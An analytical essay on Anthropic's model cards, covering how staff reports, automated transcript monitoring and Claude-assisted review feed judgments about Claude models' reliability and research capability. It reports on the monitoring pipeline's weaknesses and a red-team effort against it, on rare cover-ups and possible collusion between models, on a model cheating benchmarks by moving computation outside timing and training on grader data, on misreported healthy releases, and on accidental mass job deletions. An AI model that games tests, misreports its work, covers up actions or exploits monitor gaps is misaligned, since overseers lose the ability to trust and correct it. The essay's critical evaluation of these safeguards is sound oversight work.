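The monitoring system covers far more use than any group of people could. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the separate risk report on Mythos Preview, describes the process. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous frontier model, checks transcripts from most internal users after the fact, covering the most common coding agents most thoroughly and sampling the rest. It flags roughly 1% of the traffic, and a second automated stage removes common false alarms and summarizes what remains. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week. If they kept that pace from February 24 to April 7, they read about 300.

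When a case looks serious, someone reports it on the company's Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into it. They may undo the damage, add a safeguard or change how they train the model. They are less likely to investigate a rare failure that has no clear path to a major incident.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. When staff hid five transcripts from a practice attack in a day's traffic, the later filtering stage passed four of them on to researchers. This is the only test of that stage that Anthropic reports, and it is very small. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses. None were as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and the company has since fixed some of them. In real use, the system caught several of the most important incidents and some dishonesty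 that had otherwise gone unnoticed.

Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a shared computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the system's later stage failed to pass them on. Anthropic thinks this is because that stage concentrates on routes to catastrophe. A reliability engineer would care about this kind of mistake. The filter keeps the volume of reports manageable for safety researchers, but it also removes some of the operational faults that a customer would most want to know about. Those faults then have to reach the model card by another route. Because people tend to notice when their jobs are deleted, that might not have been hard for these two incidents.

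Besides adjusting training, Anthropic responded to the monitoring by adding safeguards against sharing confidential material. It also urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Of the card's caveats, this warning most clearly came from incidents in internal use.

There is less evidence about the final version. Nearly all the significant incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier snapshots. Anthropic found no clear cover-up by the final version, but cover-ups had appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts before, and staff had used the final version for only part of the six weeks. Unless they produced millions of transcripts in that time, they would probably have seen no cover-ups even if the training changes had done nothing. Tests of specific behavior give better evidence of improvement. Anthropic says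 only that the final model is greatly improved and that these tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent".

### Claude's search of the issue reports

Anthropic staff also file reports when something goes wrong in their work with Claude. For the card's chapter on catastrophic risk, Anthropic needed examples of tasks at which Mythos Preview did worse than the company's human researchers. Anthropic had Claude search these reports and summarize the relevant cases, and people then vetted the results. The card includes three examples, which come from various snapshots, though Anthropic believes the problems are broadly representative.

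The company looked for cases that illustrated a wider problem and were easy to share. The second condition probably makes reliability engineers' cases less likely to be chosen, because an account of a real outage is hard to follow without details of the company's systems, which are often confidential.

One worry about relying on Claude to choose evidence about Claude is that a model might deliberately protect another model. Anthropic checked for this in its monitoring and grading, though not specifically in the search of issue reports. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, a good part of them picked at random or by keyword so that the choice did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the models had missed and no sign of deliberate tampering. They also staged situations where a model might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself, and saw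 nothing worrying. These tests were few and, by Anthropic's own account, probably not very realistic.

Models from the same family may also share blind spots, which seems to me the more serious worry for everyday faults. Suppose a model wrongly blames an outage on a software update because the two happened at the same time. A related model searching for errors may accept the same explanation. Human vetting doesn't solve this, because the vetters see only the cases that Claude selected. Reading a random sample of the reports by hand would show roughly how much the search misses.

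### Changes in later cards

Anthropic changed its methods twice within about two months. The failure examples in its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 came from about 5,600 sessions, all with the final version of the model, which removed the uncertainty about snapshots. Anthropic describes the problems in these sessions as "manually flagged", so the method still depended on someone noticing and flagging each one.

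For the June card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic had Claude check 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for clear problems that seemed fixable and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Claude then grouped the problems, and the card gives the size of each group. For example, the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact in 41 of the uses. The card's first example is a software release that the model wrongly reported as healthy, so this method can detect operational faults as well as broken rules.

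I think the June method is better because it gives readers a count and a total and doesn't rely on anyone to complain. Its weaknesses are that Claude makes the first selection and that the sample is small. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in the 886 uses could still occur in about one use in 300.

Both cards also report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. In May, Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate but said it didn't clearly link staff complaints that Opus 4.8 stopped work early to interpretability researchers' evidence that Opus 4.8 knew it was taking a shortcut. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable".

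The June review was less impressive. Mythos Preview wrote about "my alignment properties", although the draft described a different model, and Anthropic thought the review's tone was slightly warmer than its list of concerns justified. The company had also found that, unless told otherwise, the model looked up its earlier reviews and wrote something very similar. Even so, comparing a draft with the internal discussion behind it can reveal omissions that no outside reader could find. The June review covered only the alignment chapter, so it would not have helped a reliability engineer whose paragraph was missing from another part of the card.

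In both cards, Anthropic says that some of the staff feedback is inconsistent with its measurements, but that none of it significantly contradicts the overall picture. Anthropic doesn't say which feedback is inconsistent, which is unfortunate because the disagreement could mean either that users were generalizing from a few bad days or that the tests had missed something.

The July card for Claude Opus 5 keeps the informal reports, the monitoring and Claude's review, but its table of contents lists no section of failure examples. None of these three later cards has a chapter of staff impressions, which is where the reliability engineers' paragraph appeared in the Mythos Preview card.

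In the July card, Anthropic reported that monitoring had found no malicious actions, and it assessed the risk from misaligned behavior as very low. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Monitoring of everyday work can easily miss what a model does in an unusual setting.

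Anything similar from OpenAI or Google is harder to find. Engineers at both companies presumably also use new models before release and complain about them, so the difference may be in what the companies publish rather than what they collect.

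## What Anthropic's reliability engineers reported about its models

Anthropic's reliability engineers reported three weaknesses in Claude Mythos Preview. It can't safely work unsupervised in production, it confuses correlation with causation, and it tends to settle on a single root cause in incident retrospectives. They also said it was good at gathering signals at the start of an outage and at unfamiliar work with a clear goal. Anthropic put their eight-sentence paragraph near the end of a mostly enthusiastic section on software engineering.

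Anthropic doesn't say which engineers wrote the paragraph. Alex Palcuie, a member of its reliability team, had described very similar problems a few weeks earlier, at the software conference QCon London in March 2026. He used to be a reliability engineer for Google's cloud service, and he spent his first three months at Anthropic as the only person on call for the system that runs Claude. Palcuie says in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude does not fix the company's incidents by itself. He points out that his team might not need to hire so many people if a language model could be on call.

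The talk describes the cases that the card leaves out. Both accounts come from the same small team, so the talk doesn't independently confirm the card. Anthropic's staff had no access to Mythos Preview before February 24, so at least some of Palcuie's stories are about earlier models.

### Gathering signals

Palcuie divides responding to an outage into four stages: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. He takes the stages from a US Air Force colonel's account of why some fighter pilots win. He considers language models superhuman at observing, because they can query many sources of data at once and don't get bored after thousands of lines of logs.

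Palcuie's main example is from New Year's Eve 2025, when requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with internal server errors. He asked Claude Code to investigate. He had already written it a guide on how a request travels through Anthropic's servers, and a company-wide file explained which database tables to use.

Within seconds, Claude found the failing code, which processed images and had been live for weeks without trouble. Claude opened several failed requests and saw that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all had started that night. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts that shared an email template and had signed up at nine per minute. The other 3,800 had sat unused since December 28. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors, because this was fraud. He says he would otherwise have reported a bug to the team responsible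 for the code, and would not have paged the account-abuse team on a holiday.

Claude reached this conclusion entirely from correlations, a kind of evidence that Anthropic's engineers distrust in an outage. The reasoning worked here because two hundred unrelated customers would not all choose to send 22 images on the same evening. Palcuie also says this case changed his mind about the technology, so it is probably one of the best results he has seen, not a typical one.

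In a second, more ordinary case, some of Anthropic's server programs were crashing, and Palcuie began reading the logs himself. A colleague who had been on the team for two or three months, and had not yet trained for on-call work, gave the logs to Claude. Claude found the file, the line number and the failed check before Palcuie had finished two pages.

The card similarly says that Mythos Preview has found the outliers and what is breaking by the time an engineer has opened two dashboards. This speed is a fairly safe strength to rely on because an engineer can quickly check whether a reported line of code or spike on a graph is there, although explaining the spike is harder.

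### Mistaking a result for a cause

The engineers report that Mythos Preview "frequently" mistakes correlation for causation. Palcuie's example of this is an outage that Anthropic has had many times.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which stay the same as the text gets longer. Servers save these lists in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. If the servers lose it, they have to reprocess many prompts from the beginning, which takes much more computing power than they have available.

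On Palcuie's graphs of these outages, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Claude concludes from the graph that demand has risen and Anthropic should add servers, although the actual fault is the lost cache. Palcuie had corrected this mistake six or seven times.

Invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose a request takes 1 unit of computing if the cache can help and 10 units if it can't. If *r* requests arrive each second and the cache helps with a share *h* of them, the load on the servers is *r* × (10 − 9*h*). At an average of one request per second, with the cache helping on 80% of requests, the load is 2.8, which is below the servers' assumed capacity of 4.

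| Situation (invented figures) | Requests per second | Share cached | Load | Capacity of 4 | Capacity of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1 | 80% | 2.8 | Works | Works |
| Twice as many requests | 2 | 80% | 5.6 | Fails | Works |
| Cache lost | 1 | 0% | 10 | Fails | Fails |
| Cache lost and twice as many requests | 2 | 0% | 20 | Fails | Fails |

If demand has doubled, Claude's advice is right, and doubling the number of servers will end the outage. If the cache has failed, doubling the capacity to 8 still leaves it below the load of 10, so the company would have paid for extra servers and users would still be getting errors. Restoring the cache brings the load back to 2.8 without new servers. Even a partial repair is enough in this example, because the load falls to 4 once the cache can help with two thirds of the requests.

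The last row of the table is closest to Palcuie's graphs, where requests also rise. The outage itself can cause that rise, because losing the cache forces servers to repeat work and customers' software often resends failed requests. In that case, Claude has cause and effect backwards, and the errors are causing the extra requests.

A graph of requests and errors can't settle the matter, but a few other measurements would:

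- **The share of requests that the cache helps with.** This collapses if the cache has failed, and stays near 80% if demand has risen.
- **Computing work per request.** In the example it jumps from 2.8 to 10 if the cache has failed, and otherwise stays the same.
- **The number of different users, or of requests not counting repeats.** A real surge in demand raises these, while automatic resending does not.
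- **The order of events.** In a surge, requests increase before the errors start. In a cache failure, the cache figures drop first.

Palcuie admits that people make the same mistake, and often blame the latest software change just because it came shortly before the trouble. He diagnoses this outage correctly because he has seen it many times. A new colleague will probably believe Claude's confident answer, and may then waste time on capacity. Claude doesn't retain Palcuie's correction between sessions unless he adds it to the instruction file Claude reads. He says that this fixes the cache case but leaves Claude just as likely to go wrong in "the other 99 situations".

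The engineers add that Mythos Preview can't change course to consider different hypotheses. However, according to the same section of the card, when the model reviews code it tends to find the root cause of a bug and not only its symptoms. Code is easier in one important way, because the reviewer can read all of it, run it, and rerun it after a change.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more direct test. Its researchers took 129 moments from real sessions in which a person had gone down a wrong path, such as while investigating why a training run kept crashing. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person was going wrong,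 and a model that can spot someone else's dead end may still be bad at leaving its own, which is what the reliability engineers complained about.

### Choosing a mitigation

An engineer can apply a generic mitigation without a full diagnosis, but still has to pick the right one. In the cache example, adding servers is the wrong generic mitigation.

Palcuie uses Claude's guesses about the cause of an outage without trusting them. Anthropic keeps a record of large changes across the company, and he asks Claude which of them happened near the start of the outage. Claude tends to say that it has found the root cause, but Palcuie treats its answer as a few possibilities. If one of the changes is easy to undo, he recommends undoing it and watching whether the errors fall. This is a rough test of whether the change caused the errors. It can mislead, because the errors might have been about to fall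 anyway. Some changes are also dangerous to reverse.

The card doesn't report whether anyone let Mythos Preview apply mitigations by itself and saw it fail. The engineers may have based their judgment on the actions it proposed. They write that it "still" can't apply mitigations alone, which suggests they had reached the same view of earlier models.

Palcuie adapts the car industry's levels of self-driving to describe how far automation has gone. At level 2, software detects the problem and people do the rest. At level 3, where he places Anthropic, people and AI respond together. At level 4, people would no longer be involved in the response. He would like to reach level 4, partly because being woken at three in the morning is bad for people, and partly because engineers could then spend their time preventing outages.

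Claude has to some extent taken over incident prevention before mitigation. According to *When AI builds itself*, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also calculated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It makes sense that engineers would trust Claude with prevention sooner, because they can test a fix before it reaches users, whereas a mitigation affects users at once.

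### Writing the retrospective

When engineers ask Mythos Preview for an incident retrospective, it focuses on one root cause "more often than not" and ignores other contributing factors. Palcuie has the same complaint about Claude in general. He gives it the Slack messages from the incident, a transcript of the video call and a template taken mostly from Google's book on reliability engineering. Claude is good at the tedious work of putting the events in order, but it jumps to a single cause, while he thinks every outage has more than one.

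Part of the problem is missing information. For example, Claude has no record of why a team never tested its backup database, because nobody wrote the reason down. An engineer who was there could supply the reason, but a better model would not necessarily be able to.

Palcuie warns most strongly that people will be tempted to share the draft without checking it, because it reads well and is mostly right. He says that a company loses track of the truth if many such documents spread through it, and that he has seen this happen. The errors also multiply if Claude later reads old retrospectives to advise on what to fix. For example, a company that wrongly recorded five cache failures as capacity shortages would probably plan to buy more servers.

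His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do note wherever it is unsure, and nobody treats the document as official until people have resolved every note. This is sensible, but it only catches mistakes where Claude is unsure and says so. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. If Claude stated a wrong root cause this way, there would be no note telling people to check it.

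### Unfamiliar work with a clear goal

The second strength showed in a job that the reliability team in London got because of time zones. The engineers had to set up a model in a production environment with unusual constraints, and they were unfamiliar with both the task and the constraints. Mythos Preview worked through the setup step by step. Whenever it hit an error, it looked at how other environments handled the same thing, searched earlier code changes and read the documentation.

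The London job was also production work, so the engineers have no blanket objection to using the model in production. This job was easier to get right because each failed attempt produced an error message, there were working environments to copy from, and the team could tell when the job was finished. Presumably nobody depended on the new environment yet, so a mistake would only have wasted time.

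*When AI builds itself* describes a similar case from a live incident. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

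Changing one setting while keeping the others fixed is the standard way to tell causes from coincidences, and Claude evidently can do it. This works for crashing training jobs because there are thousands of them and Claude can run another. It is harder on a public service, which has only one stream of users, whose traffic keeps changing while the engineer experiments. Anthropic chose this case to show how capable Claude has become, so it isn't evidence of how often such investigations fail.

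### How far to trust the paragraph

The paragraph includes no incident count, error rate or named snapshot. "Frequently" could mean one outage in five or four in five. "More often than not" is a little more exact because it means over half of the retrospectives, but four out of six would be much weaker evidence than forty out of sixty. The claim that the model can't change course is the most sweeping and the easiest to doubt, because testers saw it catch a subagent's mistake and fix the underlying problem. The engineers probably mean that it sticks to its first theory during an outage, but they don't give an example.

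There is also no comparison with human engineers, who make mistakes too, especially late at night. Without a figure for those mistakes, readers can't tell whether the model is worse than the engineer it would replace or only worse than an ideal engineer.

To decide whether to leave the model in charge, a reader would need to know how bad its mistakes are as well as how common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a correct mitigation by the model ends an outage 10 minutes sooner than an engineer would, and a wrong one makes it last an hour longer. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of outages, it saves an average of 10 × (1 − *e*) minutes per outage and adds 60 × *e*. It therefore shortens outages on average only if it is wrong in fewer than one in seven. If a wrong mitigation adds only 10 minutes, the model can be wrong almost half the time and still shorten outages on average.

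The paragraph still deserves some trust, because the engineers handle outages for a living and are criticizing their employer's product in a document their employer published. They also praise the product where they think it does well. A few cases that experts understand thoroughly are enough to establish that a failure is real, though not how often it happens. A customer about to give the model sole control of a live service therefore has good enough reason to wait.

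A stronger version would report:

- which snapshot the engineers used, and what instructions, data and permissions it had
- how many outages they observed, and how they chose them
- how often the model's first diagnosis matched the one that engineers later agreed on
- how often its proposed mitigation would have helped, changed nothing or made things worse
- how often it dropped a wrong theory after seeing evidence against it
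- how many of the contributing factors in the final retrospective it found
- how the engineer on call did on the same outages

Anthropic could gather most of this safely by giving the model read-only access during outages and recording what it would have done. The sample would not have to be large. If 10 of 50 first diagnoses were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 11% and 33%, which is a wide range but much more precise than "frequently". Anthropic could publish the totals without revealing any details of its systems.

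### A release that Claude called healthy

The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 comes closer to this standard. Its first example is a reliability failure that Anthropic describes almost minute by minute.

An engineer had just released a change that affected classifiers, programs that sort or screen requests, and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude searched for only one type of error and missed 77,000 errors that built up under a different name. About six minutes in, it reported that there were no errors. An hour later it still saw no reason to turn the change off, though it left the decision to the engineer.

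After people recognized the incident, Claude investigated and estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, when the true figure was around a million. It then attributed a third type of error to the release. The engineer found this strange and asked whether Claude was sure. Claude checked the times and found that the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the release. It had repeated a subagent's claim without noticing that the supposed effect came before the cause. By Claude's count, this was the third time in the review that the engineer's doubts had exposed a real mistake.

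Claude could have tested its guess in seconds by comparing two timestamps, but it didn't. This case therefore can't be excused as a hard problem, unlike the cache case, where the graph really is ambiguous. It also makes the explanation from the London job look incomplete. Claude did change its mind each time the engineer objected, so it was able to correct itself when a person prompted it.

The example also shows a gap in the April advice. Anthropic's engineers warned against leaving the model alone to apply mitigations, but keeping a person in charge doesn't help much if that person's information comes only from the model. In this case, Claude applied no mitigations and the engineer kept control throughout. However, the engineer was relying on Claude to report trouble, and for at least an hour it reported that all was well.

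Anthropic counted 41 unchecked guesses, including this failure, in its sample of 886 everyday uses. That rate, about 4.6%, covers all kinds of work, not outages specifically. The other four examples in the card involve tasks such as editing a report or merging code. Anthropic also chose its examples partly for their severity.

### Claude on call for the build system

By September 2026, Anthropic had made Claude the first responder for one kind of incident. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by an engineer on its continuous integration team, covers failures in the system that tests engineers' code changes and prepares them for release. When this system breaks, the company's own engineers have to wait, but customers may not notice, so it is a safer place to try out Claude than the service Palcuie looks after.

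Claude reads every relevant alert and uses written rules to decide whether to wake someone. If there is an incident, it sends subagents to check different sources, then writes a report. Its first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after the incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the root cause within 4 minutes. Claude wrote the first report in every recent incident that had one.

In one case, a colleague messaged the engineer at ten at night because 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a new feature that morning, and that switching the feature off would be safe. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that everything was back to normal.

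All these figures measure speed. Anthropic gives no accuracy rate, though it acknowledges that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time. A wrong report after 14 minutes could be worse than no report, for the reason Palcuie gave about new colleagues. The article also promotes a product, Claude Tag, which brings Claude into a company's Slack channels, so it is likely to feature successes.

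People still carry out most of the repairs. Claude advises them on when to take part of the system out of use or add capacity, and it writes fixes for the engineer to review. The starter kit that Anthropic offers to customers has read-only access. For planned releases, however, the engineer built a separate agent that gradually switches a new feature on for more traffic, watches for problems, and can automatically turn the feature back down. Turning down a new feature is a generic mitigation, so Anthropic does let Claude apply one alone during planned releases. The risk is smaller than in an open-ended outage because the agent controls one switch, can identify what it just changed, and can easily reverse it.

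The team seems less cautious about retrospectives than Palcuie. Claude writes one after each incident and automatically adds it to a file of lessons that it reads at the start of every new investigation, which is the loop he warned about. Colleagues can catch mistakes when they edit the file in a shared code repository or decide which patterns to add to Claude's main instructions. But Anthropic doesn't say that anyone has to review an entry before Claude relies on it. In one entry, Claude recorded the lesson "query the data first, then theorize" after the engineer made an assumption from a settings file before checking the data.

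Palcuie had another worry in March, which he admitted he could not resolve. Experienced responders are good because they have been through painful outages. If Claude handles the easy incidents, junior engineers never practice on them and may be unprepared for a serious one that Claude cannot solve. Senior engineers might also lose the motivation to fix underlying problems once these no longer wake them up. The loss of expertise would affect model cards too, because an engineer who has only ever read Claude's reports may not recognize a lost cache, and so may not know that Claude's explanation is wrong.

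### Reliability findings in later cards

The model cards for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have no chapter of staff impressions, where Palcuie's cache story and the London job would fit, and no heading for reliability engineering. The closest material is elsewhere.

| Card (2026) | Where the nearest findings appear | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Staff impressions, under software engineering | The reliability engineers' paragraph |
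| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Comparison with human researchers; tests of thoroughness | The release wrongly called healthy, and four other examples; overconfidence and "lazy investigation" |
| Opus 5, July | Informal reports from staff; tests of honesty | Confident answers despite doubt; "lazy investigation" |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Comparison with human researchers; a test called CoBench | General weaknesses; skill at diagnosing past problems |

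The September card is vaguer than the June one about everyday failures. It quotes no examples and gives no counts, and its section on pilot use no longer has a heading for informal reports. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 often states easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is, and keeps trying actions that aren't working. The last sounds like the April complaint about changing course. The card also reports fewer reckless actions, which Anthropic credits partly to the model's better behavior and partly to stronger controls on the tools it can use. A customer without those controls might see less improvement.

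Of the evaluations in these cards, CoBench comes closest to the stronger evidence that the April paragraph lacked. It consists of problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. The model gets the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past moment and has to diagnose the root cause. Another model then compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites a score of 62.8% from the company's August report and calls it remarkably high. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so a model's success rate on all such problems would be higher than its score.

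CoBench has two limitations for reliability work. It tests diagnosis from a frozen record, so it can't show whether a model would apply the wrong mitigation while users were waiting. It also grades each answer against "the root cause", in the singular, so a model could do well by naming one correct cause and leaving out all the contributing factors, depending on how detailed the grading instructions are. The engineers criticized this habit in retrospectives.

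According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on CoBench than Opus 5, but Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests that the model may have run shorter investigations than it could have.

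## How staff reports are used to judge a model's capabilities

Anthropic also uses staff reports to judge how dangerous a model is. One of its concerns is that a model able to do AI research could help build a more capable successor, which could then do the same, and that development might become too fast for safety work to keep up. The RSP sets a threshold for this capability, and staff experience with Claude has become the main evidence on whether a model has crossed it.

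The threshold changed in early 2026. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic mainly asked whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two months later, for Mythos Preview, it asked whether the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or whether automation was dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

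### Research tests that models outgrew

In May 2025, Anthropic could still rely largely on automated tests to judge a model's capabilities. It had built collections of research tasks, and a model that failed them clearly lacked skills that a researcher needs. On one collection, any score below 0.6 meant that the model had not reached the threshold, and Anthropic reported 0.355 for Claude Opus 4. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview scored 0.65.

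A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because short tasks don't cover much of a researcher's job. Once models began to pass, the tests were no longer much use for ruling anything out. The table gives results from a second collection for Mythos Preview and its June successor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic estimated how long a human expert would need to reach each threshold.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Threshold | Human effort |
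|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code for AI chips | 399× | 431× | 300× | 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, so lower is better) | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.3 | 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 61× | 70× | 4× | 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 30.9 | 29.5 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 77.2% | 85.3% | 90% | 40 hours |

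Neither model passed the compiler task. Anthropic claims in the text of the April card that Mythos Preview beat the human thresholds on every task, but correctly notes one exception in the table's caption.

Automated scores also need human checking. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat. It moved computation outside the timed part of the program, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's data. Anthropic threw out those runs, and people checked the top scores by hand. In June, Anthropic found that the training-speed test had been running on whatever type of processor each machine had. The April card gives Mythos Preview 52× on that test, and the 61× in the table comes from a rerun on fixed hardware.

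### From staff impressions to a determination

To assess Mythos Preview's capabilities, Anthropic first drew on weeks of use by its own staff. Eighteen of them answered a survey about the model's strengths and limits. Claude and human reviewers picked three failures from the company's internal issue reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer then concluded that the model did not seem close to being able to replace research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic calls this a qualitative judgment, based on the officer's dealings with employees and observations of how their research was going.

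Nobody could reach the conclusion from the survey and the excerpts alone. Anthropic offers the excerpts to try to convey an intuition, and admits that the basis for the judgment is hard to show to outsiders. Readers can check only whether the published evidence fits the judgment.

In the first excerpt, a user wanted a tutorial on adapting optimizations for graphics chips to a different kind of AI chip. Mythos Preview wrote a long document with interactive figures, but its central point was irrelevant to the models Anthropic runs, and it described a function that doesn't exist. The user asked twice for fact-checking and still found errors. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it mistook the target for the progress so far.

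The second excerpt concerns whether Anthropic's interface for developers rejects two user messages in a row. Mythos Preview correctly answered that it does not, but then changed its answer because it recalled an outdated passage of documentation. When the user asked for a test, the model sent the messages and they went through. A single request would have settled the matter before the model changed its answer.

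In the third case, Mythos Preview finished making a program faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky timing. It noted that a typical run took about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best. Anthropic describes that run as roughly two standard deviations from the norm. Chance alone would produce three or four results that low in 160 identical runs, so the record wasn't evidence that the program had become any faster.

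Three failures are weak evidence that a model can't replace researchers, because someone who searched enough reports would find three however capable the model was. To use invented figures, if a model good enough to replace a researcher still made an embarrassing mistake in one session out of 1,000, then 10,000 sessions would contain about ten such mistakes, more than enough for a model card to list three.

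Two other facts make the excerpts more convincing. Anthropic says several full-time employees had been working on these problems for months, and it doesn't expect better prompting or more persistent feedback to fix them in general. External testers also noticed similar faults. They gave an early snapshot a machine learning problem with no published solution, and it found four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find as much. But they also reported that the snapshot judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. They had severely limited its time, which may explain part of the shortfall.

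### What eighteen answers can show

One of the 18 people surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Anthropic considered these answers consistent with a model that can't yet replace such a person.

Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, a single yes would leave a wide range of possibilities. Let *p* be the share of all staff who would say yes. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of *p* at which a survey of 18 would have only a 2.5% chance of producing at least one yes:

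1 − (1 − *p*)^18 = 0.025, so *p* is about 0.1%.

The upper end is the value at which the survey would have only a 2.5% chance of producing one yes or none:

(1 − *p*)^18 + 18 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^17 = 0.025, so *p* is about 27%.

The survey therefore can't show whether an opinion is held by one eccentric employee or by a quarter of the staff. The table applies the same method to Anthropic's other surveys. The last row is based on the assumption that the four people who wanted three more months don't include the one who thought the model was ready.

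| Card | What a yes meant | Yes answers | 95% interval for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | It can completely automate a junior researcher's work | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, first answers | It could replace an entry-level researcher now or within three months | 5 of 16 | 11% to 59% |
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up | The same | 0 of 16 | 0% to 21% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It can replace an entry-level researcher now | 1 of 18 | 0.1% to 27% |
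| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could do so now or within three months | 5 of 18 | 10% to 53% |

None of these was a random sample. For Opus 4, Anthropic had four people each spend over two hours testing the model on their own research, taking notes and keeping transcripts. It also set criteria in advance for a reassuring result, one of which was that fewer than half of them said yes. This was the most careful of the surveys but also the smallest. Even if half of all researchers would have said yes, four picked at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of all saying no.

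Later surveys of this kind concentrated on heavy users of Claude. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs. It explains that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't have an informed opinion of it. Anthropic doesn't explain in the Mythos Preview card how it chose the 18.

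### The follow-up conversations

The way Anthropic handled the February answers is more troubling than the small numbers. Two of the 16 respondents said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three more said it probably could within three months. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Its summary of the results then gave the count as 0 of 16.

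Anthropic had good reason to question the five who said yes, because several had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. But Anthropic doesn't mention contacting any of the other 11, some of whom may have misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. If misunderstandings were equally common in both groups, most would have been among the 11, since that group was larger. Questioning only the people who said yes can lower the count but never raise it. An employee asked about a surprising answer may also guess which answer was expected.

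In April, Anthropic skipped the clarifying conversation. It suspected that one would have lowered the numbers, as it had for the previous model. That may be true, but the earlier drop is poor evidence, since those numbers could only have gone down. At least the April card gives readers people's original answers. The February card gives both versions, but its summary includes only the revised one.

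The original answers also changed surprisingly little. About 31% of the February group and 28% of the April group thought a replacement was possible within three months, although Mythos Preview was a much better model. The April group may have been more sceptical, or people may expect more of an entry-level researcher as models improve. With groups this small, the similarity could also be due to chance.

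### How much faster staff think they work

A model might greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. To assess this, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The geometric mean of their answers, which a few very high estimates skew less than they would an ordinary average, was about 4×. For Opus 4.6 in February, the median gain was 100%, or 2×.

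In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic had set a limit for such estimates in advance. The median had to be below 3× to rule the threshold out. Mythos Preview would probably have failed that test, although a geometric mean can differ from a median. By February 2026, Anthropic no longer set a limit before the survey.

Anthropic argues that personal productivity is a poor guide to the pace of research, because researchers also need computing power to try out promising ideas at scale. It estimates that the overall gain in pace from Mythos Preview was below 2×, and that staff would have to be roughly ten times more productive again to reach 2×. The card doesn't include the calculation, but a simple version would be:

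gain in pace = (gain in productivity)^*e*

Here *e* is the elasticity, which measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. The argument depends on its value, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40× productivity gain, then *e* is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a 4× gain speeds up progress by only about 1.3×. If *e* were 0.5, a 4× gain would be enough to double the pace.

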